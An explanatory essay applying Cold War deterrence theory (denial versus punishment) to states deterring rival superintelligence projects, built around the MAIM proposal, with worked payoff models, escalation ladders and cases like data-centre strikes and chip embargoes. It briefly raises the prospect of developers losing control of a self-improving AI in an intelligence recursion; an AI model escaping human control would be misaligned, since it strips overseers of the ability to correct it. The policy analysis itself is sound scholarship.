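# Deterrence by Denial and Deterrence by Punishment for AI Projects

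## What it means to deter an AI project

Deterrence means persuading someone not to start an action by threatening to make it fail or to harm them in response. Most writing on the subject concerns war, especially nuclear war. Since 2025, a smaller number of writers have asked whether the same methods could deter a state from trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before its rivals do. A state that fears such an attempt can threaten to stop the project from succeeding, which is deterrence by denial, or to retaliate even if the project succeeds, which is deterrence by punishment.

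The present debate began in March 2025, when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would respond to any state's bid for sole control of advanced AI with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. The prospect of sabotage would keep each state from trying. They named this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and claimed that the AI powers are already in it. Critics dispute several steps in this argument, but much of the later debate starts from MAIM.

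### The parts of an AI project

A frontier AI project tries to build a model that can do more than any existing one. It needs compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Compute comes from specialised chips, which developers install in data centres with memory, cooling equipment and a large supply of electricity. Researchers design the algorithms, the procedures by which a model learns from data. During pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. During post-training, developers refine the model with specialised data and practice on tasks. The result is a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, in as many copies as the chips allow.

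Some of these ingredients are scarcer than others. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and has many engineers. But in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, thinks neither matters much at the frontier, because advanced chips and memory are what limit progress. Better algorithms can loosen that limit somewhat, since they keep increasing the capability that a given amount of compute yields.

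Compute has also shifted from pre-training to post-training. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 and would take about 55% by late 2026, while the share of pre-training would fall from 67% to 7%. AI projects in 2026 are therefore less like the single giant training run, open to being watched for and interrupted by a rival, that people often picture when they discuss stopping a project.

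The parts of an AI project also differ in ways that matter to someone threatening it. Data centres are large, immobile and visible to satellites. Weights and algorithmic ideas are information, so a thief or an insider can copy the weights, and researchers still know the ideas when they change jobs. Damage to one part may therefore leave the others intact.

### Why a state might want to get there first

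Strategists worry most about AI projects reaching superintelligence by automating AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research and development by themselves and each generation designs the next. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, which would nominally equal the labour of a million researchers. They then assume, without deriving the figure, that research would speed up only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year. Research also requires chips for experiments, and the copies would have to compete for the same chips.

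If the recursion went fast enough, the state that hosted it might gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist or retaliate effectively. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two grades of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, wreck a rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but the rival's nuclear forces would still work. If the state had a "strategic monopoly", those forces would fail too. Nuclear powers feel safe from one another largely because each has a secure second strike, meaning forces such as submarines and mobile missile launchers that can retaliate even after a first attack. An AI that could find the submarines and launchers, or an effective missile defence, would remove that safety. In this debate, a dash is a state's concentrated attempt to reach superintelligence before its rivals. The closest thing to an official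 proposal for one came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

Rivals have a second reason to fear a dash: the dashing state might lose control of what it builds. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control is likely if anyone starts a recursion at full speed. So a rival could lose whether the project goes well or badly for its owner.

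The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more sceptical about the benefits of being first. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) concerns artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Developing it first "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state would have to turn the technology into growth, weapons or influence over information at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this would not work. That seems right, and it weakens arguments that move straight from being first to dominance. But deterrence depends on what governments expect. A leadership that believes in a decisive advantage will run large risks to get one, or to keep a rival from getting one, even if CNAS turns out to be correct. As a precedent for trying to stop a rival,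 Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though it held back.

### The competition in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, American companies lead in AI, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The main Chinese developers are Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Their best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay of 30 November that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models and rarely more than a few months apart from each other, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. AI already does a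 good deal of AI research. Anthropic calculates that its Claude models "led" about 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, and did none of it with full autonomy. Claude models also did the rating, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR, an independent nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic for eleven weeks and estimated that its models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though humans still ran the process, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the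 benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

At today's pace of research, a lead of six and a half months is probably too short to let the leader disarm anybody. The worry is that the same lead could be worth much more later. If automation made the leader's research ten times faster, as in the illustration by Hendrycks and colleagues, six and a half months would contain more than five years of progress at the old rate, and a follower without the same automation would face all of it at once.

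Neither the United States nor China has announced a dash. CNAS finds that artificial general intelligence is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. President Trump called the United States the "world leader in superintelligence" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November and rejected outside controls, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that a day later he said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails", though the Chinese record of their meeting gives little detail. On these facts, the United States is more likely to dash, and China has more reason to issue threats. American writers do not always frame it that way. CNAS, for example, recommends that Washington rehearse when and how it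 might stop China.

### What a deterrent threat needs

The owner of a car park behind a row of shops puts up a sign saying that any car left for more than two hours will be clamped and its driver fined. The two-hour limit is the red line, which the owner says will trigger a response if crossed, and the clamp and fine are the threat. Whether drivers heed the threat depends on its credibility, meaning their belief that the owner is able and willing to carry it out. An owner who has no clamps, or who won't go out in the rain to use them, has little credibility. It also depends on assurance, a believable promise that nothing will happen to drivers who comply. If the owner clamps cars at random, drivers gain nothing by leaving on time. Clamping and fining drivers is deterrence by punishment. The owner could instead use deterrence by denial, fitting a barrier that opens only for the shops' customers,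 so that a commuter who hoped to park there all day would give up because the plan would fail.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that favours halting frontier AI development, illustrates the same elements for states with the example of Taiwan. The United States wants to deter a Chinese invasion. It keeps its intentions deliberately vague, but the implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack, and the threat combines possible military intervention with severe economic consequences. Successive American presidents also assured Beijing that they did not support a declaration of independence by Taiwan. This assurance matters because China would have less reason to hold back if it expected to lose the island for good anyway.

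From the literature on military deterrence MIRI draws a checklist of conditions, which in plain words are these:

1. The target cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The threatener can tell when the target crosses it.
3. The threatener can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The target believes that the threatener is able to act.
5. The target believes that the threatener is willing to act.
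6. The threatened cost outweighs what the target expects to gain.
7. The target weighs costs and benefits at all when it decides.

Assurance is not on the list, though MIRI closes by recommending research on pairing threats with inducements and credible promises to share the benefits of AI. The omission matters because a government that expects sabotage whether or not it shows restraint has a strong reason to hurry.

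A threat of denial makes a rival less confident that it will get what it wants, while a threat of punishment makes it expect harm even if it does. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder drew this distinction in the late 1950s with nuclear weapons in mind. Threats can also aim to make a rival stop something it is already doing, which strategists call compellence and generally consider harder than deterrence.

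### What makes an AI dash unusual

AI progress is continuous, unlike an invasion, which has a beginning that everyone can see. MIRI expects the speed-up that AI gives to AI researchers to grow smoothly, so a state could approach full automation in steps, each too small to justify an attack. Even a developer can find it hard to tell when a line has been crossed. Anthropic has a safety threshold for the point at which AI assistance doubles the pace of capability progress. On 10 November 2026 it told investors that it had met this threshold, judging by what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had published a document that put its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold and called the assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the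 direction of the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If the developer and an invited reviewer can disagree about this with access to internal data, a foreign intelligence service would struggle to announce a line and know when a rival had crossed it.

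Most of the work also goes on inside private companies. A threat against a government has to change what a firm does, and the government may not control the firm or know much about its plans. It may not want to intervene either, since MIRI suggests that states could let companies continue for fear of hurting their own chance of winning. Outsiders can verify very little. When Anthropic said in November that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside the company had ever seen the original date. METR had far better access than any rival state could expect, yet its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

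AI is also unusually dual-use. A model that programs better for paying customers will probably also be better at AI research, and MIRI points out that developers can get closer to automating that research without aiming to. A red line against dangerous progress might therefore forbid much profitable progress too, which would make complying more expensive and the target harder to deter.

A successful AI project could also remove the means of punishing it. A car park owner can still clamp a car after its driver has overstayed, and the United States would still have its navy and its banks after an invasion of Taiwan. But if a dash produced a decisive advantage, the winner could block the missiles or shut down the networks through which the loser had promised to retaliate. A government planning a dash can foresee this, so it might not believe the threat unless the threatener could act while the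 project was still incomplete or keep some means of retaliation that even a superintelligence could not remove.

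## How deterrence theory separated denial from punishment

Strategists in the 1950s also faced the problem that the target of a threat might not believe it. The Soviet Union had far more troops in Europe than NATO, which relied on American nuclear weapons to make up the difference. In January 1954 the Eisenhower administration announced a strategy of massive retaliation, under which the United States would answer a large Soviet invasion with a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union itself. Few people doubted this threat while Soviet forces could not reach American territory. But the Soviet Union began deploying long-range bombers after 1955, and in October 1957 it launched the satellite Sputnik. Europeans began to ask whether an American president would risk American cities to save West Germany, as Yamashita recounts in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the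 Cold War*.

Glenn Snyder asked what NATO's soldiers contributed in this situation, since they probably could not beat the Soviet army and the bombers were there to prevent a war. He published an answer in a Princeton monograph, *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment* (January 1959), and expanded it in a book, *Deterrence and Defense* (1961).

### Snyder's definitions

Snyder began by separating deterrence from defence. Deterrence, he wrote, works on the enemy's intentions, while defence "reduces the enemy's 'capability' to damage or deprive us". Defence in this narrow sense means limiting a country's own losses once deterrence has failed. Earlier generations had less need of the distinction because, as Kirkus Reviews summarised Snyder's point, the same weapons had once done both jobs. A fortress discouraged an invader and also delayed him if he came. By contrast, a long-range bomber could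 destroy his cities but did much less to keep his tanks out. Torsvoll (2017), reviewing a reissue of the book, explains that for Snyder a country could therefore be able to repel an invasion but have no way to hurt the invader at home, or the reverse.

Snyder then divided deterrence itself into denial and punishment. He used "denial" to mean the ability to stop an enemy from taking territory, usually with conventional (non-nuclear) forces, and "punishment" to mean the threat of unacceptable damage, mainly with nuclear weapons. He did not think the line between them was perfectly sharp, because an army defending a border also kills many invaders, and the invader suffers those losses whether or not he takes the land. Later writers extended denial from territory to anything an adversary might want, which is how it came to cover a rival's AI project.

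### The attacker's calculation

Each kind of threat changes a different part of an attacker's reasoning. He considers what he would gain, how likely he is to gain it, how likely the defender is to respond, and how much the response would hurt. He does better to leave things alone when

(chance of success × value of success) − expected costs < value of the status quo.

Suppose a government values a neighbour's province at 100, thinks it has a 60% chance of taking it and expects to lose 20 in the fighting. Attacking is worth 40 to it, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the neighbour strengthens its border until the chance of success falls to 15%, attacking is worth −5, so denial has worked. The neighbour could instead leave the border alone and threaten damage of 200. If the government thinks there is a 25% chance the neighbour would carry out the threat, its expected losses rise by 50 and attacking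 is worth −10, so punishment has worked. If it thinks the chance is only 10%, its expected losses rise by only 20, and attacking is still worthwhile.

Some versions of the calculation do not distinguish between the two threats. Yamashita uses one by the political scientist Alexander George, in which deterrence tends to succeed if p(C + R) > (1 − p)B. Here p is the probability that the defender retaliates, C and R are the attacker's costs and risks, and B is his benefit. In this formula, the attacker gets B only if the defender does not retaliate. That fits a successful defence, but not a punishment that comes after he has already won.

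Snyder thought threats of punishment were usually less credible than threats of denial. In the comparison Yamashita takes from Snyder's 1959 monograph, punishment does more damage than denial, but the defender is less likely to carry it out because the enemy may punish the defender in turn. An attacker can also estimate its losses against a conventional defence fairly easily, because much of the information is public, but its losses in a nuclear war are very uncertain. Following Snyder, the political scientist Robert Jervis described the stability-instability paradox, in which both sides are freer to provoke each other and fight at lower levels if neither dares to start a nuclear war.

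Wirtz (2018) gives a reason to doubt that conventional costs are so easy to estimate. He calls them "contestable" and observes that governments often misjudge how a war will go. Parisians celebrated the outbreak of war in 1914, then spent years in the trenches. A denial threat can therefore be completely credible and still fail, because an attacker may be quite sure that the defender will fight but wrong about who will win.

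### Forces that are still useful after deterrence fails

If deterrence fails and the enemy attacks, troops meant for denial can still hold ground and limit the damage, which bombers meant for punishment mostly cannot do. The bombers can carry out the threat, but doing so may bring on a worse attack.

Snyder therefore judged military forces on both counts. According to Torsvoll, his criterion was to minimise the cost of the forces plus the expected losses from war, which are the probability of an attack multiplied by the losses it would cause. Suppose an attack is 10% likely and would cause losses of 500, so the expected losses are 50. Spending 10 on bombers might halve the probability, which brings the total to 35 (25 in expected losses and 10 for bombers). Spending 10 on troops might cut the probability only to 7% but also cut the losses to 300, for a total of 31 (21 in expected losses and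 10 for troops). The troops are the better purchase even though they deter less.

### What the troops added to the bombers

Snyder argued that NATO troops could make the nuclear threat more believable even if they could not win. American soldiers near the border would act as a tripwire, since a Soviet attack would kill Americans and make a president more likely to use nuclear weapons. Having enough troops to prevent a quick conquest also helped, because a nuclear threat was unlikely to make the Soviet army leave a country it had already occupied. Short-range nuclear weapons in Europe could make the threat more believable if Moscow saw them as a step toward all-out nuclear war, but less believable if they looked like a way to keep a war small.

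Too many troops could weaken the threat of nuclear retaliation. If NATO built an army that could hold off the Soviet Union without nuclear weapons, Moscow might conclude that Washington wanted to avoid using them. Yamashita puts the turning point in Snyder's argument at about 40 divisions. A long conventional war would have a similar effect, because it would give American leaders time to decide against nuclear retaliation.

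European governments had the same worry in the 1960s. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, announced a strategy of flexible response in February 1962, under which NATO would meet a conventional attack with conventional forces first and escalate if those failed. He wanted Europeans to supply more troops. They suspected that this would make American nuclear retaliation less credible and a war confined to Europe more likely, and NATO did not adopt the strategy until December 1967. A government that prepares both to sabotage a rival's AI project and to go to war over it could run into the same trouble, because better sabotage may make its threat of war less credible.

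### Conventional deterrence and the preference for denial

In *Conventional Deterrence* (1983), the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that whether non-nuclear forces prevent a war depends largely on the kind of war the attacker expects. A government that expects a quick victory by blitzkrieg is likely to attack, while one that expects a long war of attrition usually does not. This is close to Snyder's denial, except that attrition also deters through the losses it would bring, so a government might decide against attacking even if it expected to win eventually.

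Conventional threats can also be easier to believe for reasons unrelated to denial. CNA, an American defence research organisation, considers the threat of American conventional force highly credible against countries without weapons of mass destruction, because the United States is overwhelmingly superior and has shown that it will fight. That reasoning would apply to bombing a capital as well as to defending a border. The punishment Snyder described was hard to believe largely because it was nuclear and the target could respond in kind, a problem that other kinds of punishment don't always have.

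Still, most later writers prefer denial. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, reviewed the field in *Understanding Deterrence* (2018) and reported that classic studies generally find denial more reliable. An attacker is unlikely to misread troops in his path, but he may persuade himself that the defender will not dare to punish him. Zilincik and Sweijs give further reasons in *Beyond deterrence* (2023). A country can hold exercises to show that it is able to resist, but it is harder to show that it is willing to punish. Punishment also requires knowing who attacked, which can be difficult in cyberspace. And denial appeals to countries that cannot count on a powerful ally to retaliate for them.

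Supporters of denial also consider it less likely to escalate, because the defender fights where the attack takes place and need not strike the attacker's homeland. The strategist Colin Gray warned that a country that concentrates on one level of conflict, especially a low one, invites the enemy to escalate to a level where the enemy has the advantage. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, cites this warning with approval. Denial is also more stable partly because of geography. NATO troops could defend West Germany without entering Soviet territory, but a state that sabotages a rival's AI project has to reach into the rival's territory or networks, and the rival may well regard that as an attack.

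Neither denial nor punishment addresses a country's reasons for attacking. Mazarr and his colleagues examined these reasons in a larger RAND study, *What Deters and Why*. Its summary, published by the World Economic Forum as *The keys to preventing conflict between countries* (2018), describes managing a potential aggressor's motives as the first step in deterrence. For the Baltic states, it recommends better crisis communication between NATO and Russia as well as stronger NATO battalions. In the calculation above, managing motives raises the value of the status quo, as assurance does.

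### Is denial deterrence, or only defence?

Kenneth Waltz, a prominent American theorist of international relations, would not have called denial deterrence. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he described two ways to dissuade a state from attacking. A country can build defences so strong that nobody will try to overcome them, or it can frighten the attacker with the prospect of severe punishment. Waltz counted only the second as deterrence, because "to deter" literally means to stop someone by frightening him. Purely defensive forces cannot punish an attacker and so "provide no deterrence". His example of a defensive strategy was the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along its German border before the Second World War.

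The usual reply is that strong defences frighten people too. *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015), published in The American Interest, argues that an attacker facing a capable defender fears the costs he will suffer during the attack, at the place where he makes it. Waltz's own paraphrase of the defensive message, that attackers will dash themselves to pieces, sounds fairly frightening. Snyder's definition also supports this reply, because it depends only on whether a force changes the enemy's intentions. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture notes, still teaches Snyder's distinction and counts the attacker's costs as part of denial.

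Much of this disagreement is about the word "deterrence", since Waltz agreed that strong defences prevent attacks. Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* largely avoids it by listing denial and punishment as two of four ways to prevent harm, alongside norms and entanglement (mutual dependence that makes an attack hurt the attacker as well). But Waltz's objection has some merit, because an attacker who fears only failure risks no more than what the attempt uses up. In a war that loss is enormous, so the prospect of failure is usually enough to deter. When an attempt takes few resources, it may not be. If the prize is worth $100 and an attempt costs $2, even a 5% chance of success justifies the attempt.

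A failed dash for superintelligence may lose its owner less than a failed invasion would, even though the dash is very expensive, because the chips, data centres and models would still earn money. A threat that would only interrupt the dash might therefore deter less than one that would also destroy things the owner wants to keep.

### Which states choose which threat

Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, uses game theory to study how a country should divide its military budget between denial and punishment forces. In the model, a defender splits a fixed budget between the two, and an aggressor sees the split and then either attacks or accepts the status quo. The defender wants only to avoid war, but it doesn't know exactly how much the aggressor values the status quo, so it chooses the split that makes war least likely.

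The defender's chance of winning a war is Dᵐ / (Dᵐ + Aᵐ), where A is the strength of the aggressor's own denial forces. The exponent m is greater than 1, which gives the stronger side a disproportionate advantage, so a small denial force achieves almost nothing. Punishment is simpler, because each unit of it costs the aggressor the same amount, c. If the aggressor would gain W by winning and lose L by losing, its expected payoff from attacking is

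(its chance of winning × W) − (its chance of losing × L) − cP.

The best split between denial and punishment depends on the size of the defender's budget. A weak defender should spend everything on punishment, because its denial forces would hardly affect the outcome of a war. A defender of roughly equal strength should spend everything on denial. A much stronger defender should buy denial forces until they bring diminishing returns, then spend the rest on punishment.

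In Nakao's numerical example the aggressor's strength is 2, and the defender's best choice changes at budgets of 1.51 and 2.86. Working through the example gives these chances of peace:

| Defender's budget | All on denial | All on punishment | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 20% | 20% (all punishment) |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 50% (all denial) |
| 4 | 89% | 80% | 97% (2.86 on denial, 1.14 on punishment) |

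Nakao matches these results to actual countries. North Korea is weak and has put its scarce resources into nuclear weapons while its conventional forces have grown obsolete. Germany, Italy and Japan are of middling strength and rely on conventional forces. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are strong and have both nuclear and conventional forces. The middle group is poor evidence for the model, because all three countries are under American nuclear protection and have less need for punishment forces of their own. Nakao acknowledges that a two-player model fits a world of alliances badly.

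The model also leaves out the problem that most concerned Snyder, that the defender might not carry out its threat. It assumes that the defender always punishes and that the aggressor bears the full cost, cP, whether it wins or loses. Nakao's case for denial rests instead on how strongly denial affects the aggressor's chance of winning. If the defender might not follow through, punishment is worth less than the model implies. And if the aggressor could disable the defender's punishment forces by winning, as a state with a decisive advantage in AI might, it would bear that cost only when it lost. Weak defenders would suffer most, because they rely entirely on punishment.

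## Which threats against an AI project count as denial and which as punishment

Snyder was writing about armies and bombers, and he could usually tell denial from punishment by the weapon. Threats against an AI project are harder to sort this way. The same missile could be used to stop a model's training or to retaliate for a model that already exists, and a ban on chip sales could keep a rushed project from getting the chips it needs or just hurt the economy around it. It is clearer to classify a threat by what it changes in the rival's calculation.

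Writers on air power had a similar problem, since a bomber can hit almost anything. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape classed the mass killing of soldiers as punishment if the attacker is exploiting a government's fear of casualties, even though soldiers are a military target. Karl Mueller's primer for military strategists, *The Essence of Coercive Air Power*, repeats Pape's advice to work out why an attack would change the enemy's mind before deciding what to attack.

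### A simple model of the rival's choice

Imagine a government that is deciding whether to dash for superintelligence. Its expected gain from dashing rather than holding back is

p(1 − s)(V − qH) − K

Here p is the chance that the dash would succeed if no one interfered, and s is the chance that denial would stop it. V is the value of the prize. If the dash succeeds, q is the probability of punishment and H is the harm the punishment would do. K is what the government gives up by trying, whether or not the dash succeeds. All of these are the government's own estimates.

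Suppose V = 100, p = 0.5 and K = 5. Without threats, the dash is worth 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45, so the government goes ahead. If its rivals threaten sabotage and s is 0.5, the chance of success falls to 25%, but the dash is still worth 20. When s reaches 0.9, the chance of success is only 5%, and the expected prize of 5 equals K, so the dash is worth 0. If the rivals threaten punishment instead, qH has to reach 90 to have the same effect, which could mean a certain harm of 90 or a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 900.

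| Threat | What it changes | Point at which the dash stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of success | s rises | s = 0.9 |
| Denial of inputs | p falls | p = 0.05 |
| Denial of payoff | V falls | V = 10 |
| Punishment | qH rises | qH = 90 |

These numbers are only illustrations, and the result depends heavily on V, the value of the prize. If V is 1,000, qH has to reach 990 and s has to reach 0.99. Mueller thinks that denial matters more as the stakes rise, because it becomes harder to make the costs of success outweigh its benefits. The model partly supports this, since qH has to keep growing with the prize while s never has to exceed 1. But denial then has to be almost perfect. MIRI similarly worries that denial under MAIM may be too weak unless it makes failure almost certain.

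Two threats can also deter together when neither would be enough alone. If sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping the dash, the punishment needed to deter it drops from 90 to 50. This assumes that preparing one threat doesn't weaken the other. Snyder would have questioned that assumption, since he thought too many NATO divisions could make nuclear retaliation less believable.

### Three kinds of denial

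Denial of success means stopping the project itself, for example by corrupting a model during training or destroying the data centre. Most discussion of MAIM is about this kind of denial.

Denial of inputs means withholding what the project needs, such as chips or the machines that make them. It lowers p, and may also raise K if the rival has to find expensive substitutes. MIRI would move deterrence in this direction by drawing red lines around chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are easier to monitor than progress toward automated research, but restricting them would also delay some of the benefits of AI.

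Denial of payoff leaves the project alone but makes its success worth less. Pape thought states could seldom do this to an enemy, because most serious disputes are about territory, and the value a government places on territory changes slowly. Mueller also considered it rare, and gave the example of a country that threatens to destroy the assets an invader hopes to capture. It may be more practical against an AI project, because much of what the winner would gain is power over other states, and those states can limit that power by making themselves harder to attack or coerce.

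*Deterrence by Denial* (2021), a book on the theory in general, counts resilience as denial alongside defence. Several writers have begun to apply this idea to AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to deter AI-fuelled conflict through resilience. They think an all-out race would come from the expectation that the first to finish will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, offers resilience and mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

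In the model, reducing V by 50 has the same effect as increasing qH by 50. But a state that threatens punishment must still choose to retaliate after the rival has won, when retaliation may bring further harm, while a state that has already made itself resilient faces no such choice.

### Threatening sabotage and simply carrying it out

A state that secretly wrecks a rival's data centre without having threatened to may stop the project, but it has not deterred anyone, because the rival had no chance to choose differently. Thomas Schelling (1966), in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, called this brute force and contrasted it with coercion, which influences what the victim decides to do. He gave the example of a prison, which does better the more criminals it holds if its purpose is to keep them off the streets, but the fewer it has to hold if its purpose is to frighten people out of committing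 crimes. Similarly, a policy of sabotage succeeds when it wrecks an AI project, whereas a threat of sabotage succeeds when nobody attempts the project it was meant to prevent.

Mueller puts destruction and punishment at opposite ends of a spectrum, with denial in between. Denial often uses the same attacks as destruction, but it aims to convince the enemy that continuing is hopeless. Mueller classes Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor as destruction, because Israel presumably expected to set back the Iraqi weapons programme without persuading Iraq to abandon it.

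MAIM includes both brute force and deterrence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes it as pre-emption rather than retaliation, and compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. States would disrupt a project when they saw it as an imminent threat. The disruption itself would be brute force, but a government that decided not to dash because it expected disruption would have been deterred by denial. If MAIM failed to deter a dash, the disruption could still stop it.

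Pape would draw the line differently, because he defines coercion by the target's decision, not the attacker's intentions. The Allies did not expect the Axis powers to surrender before a decisive defeat, but Italy surrendered in September 1943, when the Allies held only a tiny part of the mainland. Pape counts this as successful coercion. By his definition, a state that sabotaged a rival's AI project without making any demands would have coerced the rival if it eventually gave up the project, though it would not have deterred the rival from starting.

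Brute force is also limited to goals that need no cooperation. Sabotage can destroy chips, but it can't make a government admit inspectors or stop its researchers from trying again next year. Schelling compares this to an arrest, where an officer can knock a man out, but to walk him to jail needs a painful hold that eases when he cooperates. A threat of sabotage similarly needs some assurance that compliance will bring relief.

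### Hard cases

Suppose a state threatens to fire a missile at the data centre where a rival is training a model. A strike during training might stop the project, so the threat is denial of success. After deployment, the rival has probably copied the weights elsewhere, so a strike would be mostly punishment, because the rival would lose buildings and chips but keep the model. It could also be denial of payoff, since the rival would have fewer chips to run copies of the model. If the deployed copies were designing their successor, as in an intelligence recursion, the strike might stop the next model and so count as denial of success again.

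A strike during training would also punish the rival to some extent, because the rival would lose a data centre that has value apart from the dash. Suppose the government is sure that a strike will come, thinks it has a 60% chance of stopping the dash, and values the data centre at 20 for other purposes. Denial alone leaves the dash worth 15. Losing the data centre lowers that to −5, so the government holds back.

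Sabotage that only delays a project is harder to classify. MIRI thinks sabotage would probably achieve no more than a delay, partly because developers can go back to the last undamaged version of a model, and doubts that a delay would discourage a state that hopes to dominate the world. That would depend on what the state wants, though. Getting new medicines and economic growth a year late is a modest loss, but a state that wants a decisive advantage needs a lead over its rivals, and a delay that lets them catch up could take away most of what it hoped to gain.

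Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate about MAIM, counts MAIM as having happened if attacks delay American AI development by at least six months. Such a delay would erase most of the six-and-a-half-month lead that American models have over Chinese ones in late 2026 if Chinese developers kept working at full speed. If American sabotage delayed them equally, the lead would survive. Suppose a six-month delay is certain and gives others a 70% chance of catching up, which would reduce the prize from 100 to 10. The expected prize is then 37. This is a large amount of denial, but the dash is still worth 13.5, so the government goes ahead.

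A state might also stop selling chips to a rival when it sees signs of a dash. If the project still needs the chips, losing them makes success less likely, so the threat of an embargo is denial of inputs, even though the embargo would be a reaction to something the rival did. If the rival has stockpiled enough chips or has already succeeded, the embargo mainly hurts companies that wanted them for other purposes, and the threat is punishment. Delaney groups export controls with sanctions, as pressure not directly related to AI. That fits trade penalties in general, but not a ban on chips that the project needs.

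An embargo already in force works more like a fortified border. It makes any dash less likely to succeed, but the rival goes without the chips even if it holds back, so it gains nothing from restraint and has a reason to make its own chips. The state imposing the embargo has also used up part of its threat. Pape similarly argues that a bomber who has destroyed everything the target values has nothing left to threaten. The state could still offer to relax the embargo.

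The last case is a civilian power plant that also supplies the project's data centre. Pape counts depriving residents of electricity as punishment. But if the project could not run without the plant, threatening to destroy it would also be denial of success. If the data centre had enough generators of its own, destroying the plant would barely affect the project, and the threat would be almost entirely punishment even if the attacker called it denial.

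The effect also depends on who makes the decisions. Schelling observes that the German bombs dropped on London in 1940 were pure violence to Londoners, but to Churchill's government they were a cause of inefficiency, because they made people late for work or afraid to go. A blackout could likewise terrify a city while the officials in charge of the AI project treated it as an engineering problem.

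The punishment in an attack is the loss the rival would still suffer if the project succeeded anyway and was worth everything the rival hoped. The rest of the attack's effect is denial. Many attacks will do both. According to War on the Rocks, Pape's critics often found his categories too mechanistic, and the same criticism would be fair of anyone who gave each weapon a single label.

### Where the MAIM escalation ladder becomes punishment

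Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arranged the possible responses to a dash in an escalation ladder, a series of steps of increasing severity. In MIRI's summary, the steps are covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks, and finally broader hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. MIRI thinks broader hostilities are punishment and the earlier steps are denial. This is right about the main effect of each step, because the earlier ones are aimed at the project and the last one at whatever else the rival values. But physical attacks on data centres also punish the rival, since they destroy things it would have kept.

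Even the mildest steps can deter by threatening punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to escalate their interventions to communicate discomfort and show that they are willing to go further. A small cyberattack might barely change s, because it hardly slows the project, but raise q by convincing the government that much worse will follow. Pape calls this a risk strategy, in which the attacker increases the damage gradually and keeps enough in reserve to frighten the target. For this to work, the target needs to know who is attacking and what would make them stop. Denial doesn't require this, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the prospect of sabotage can deter a government that could never trace it.

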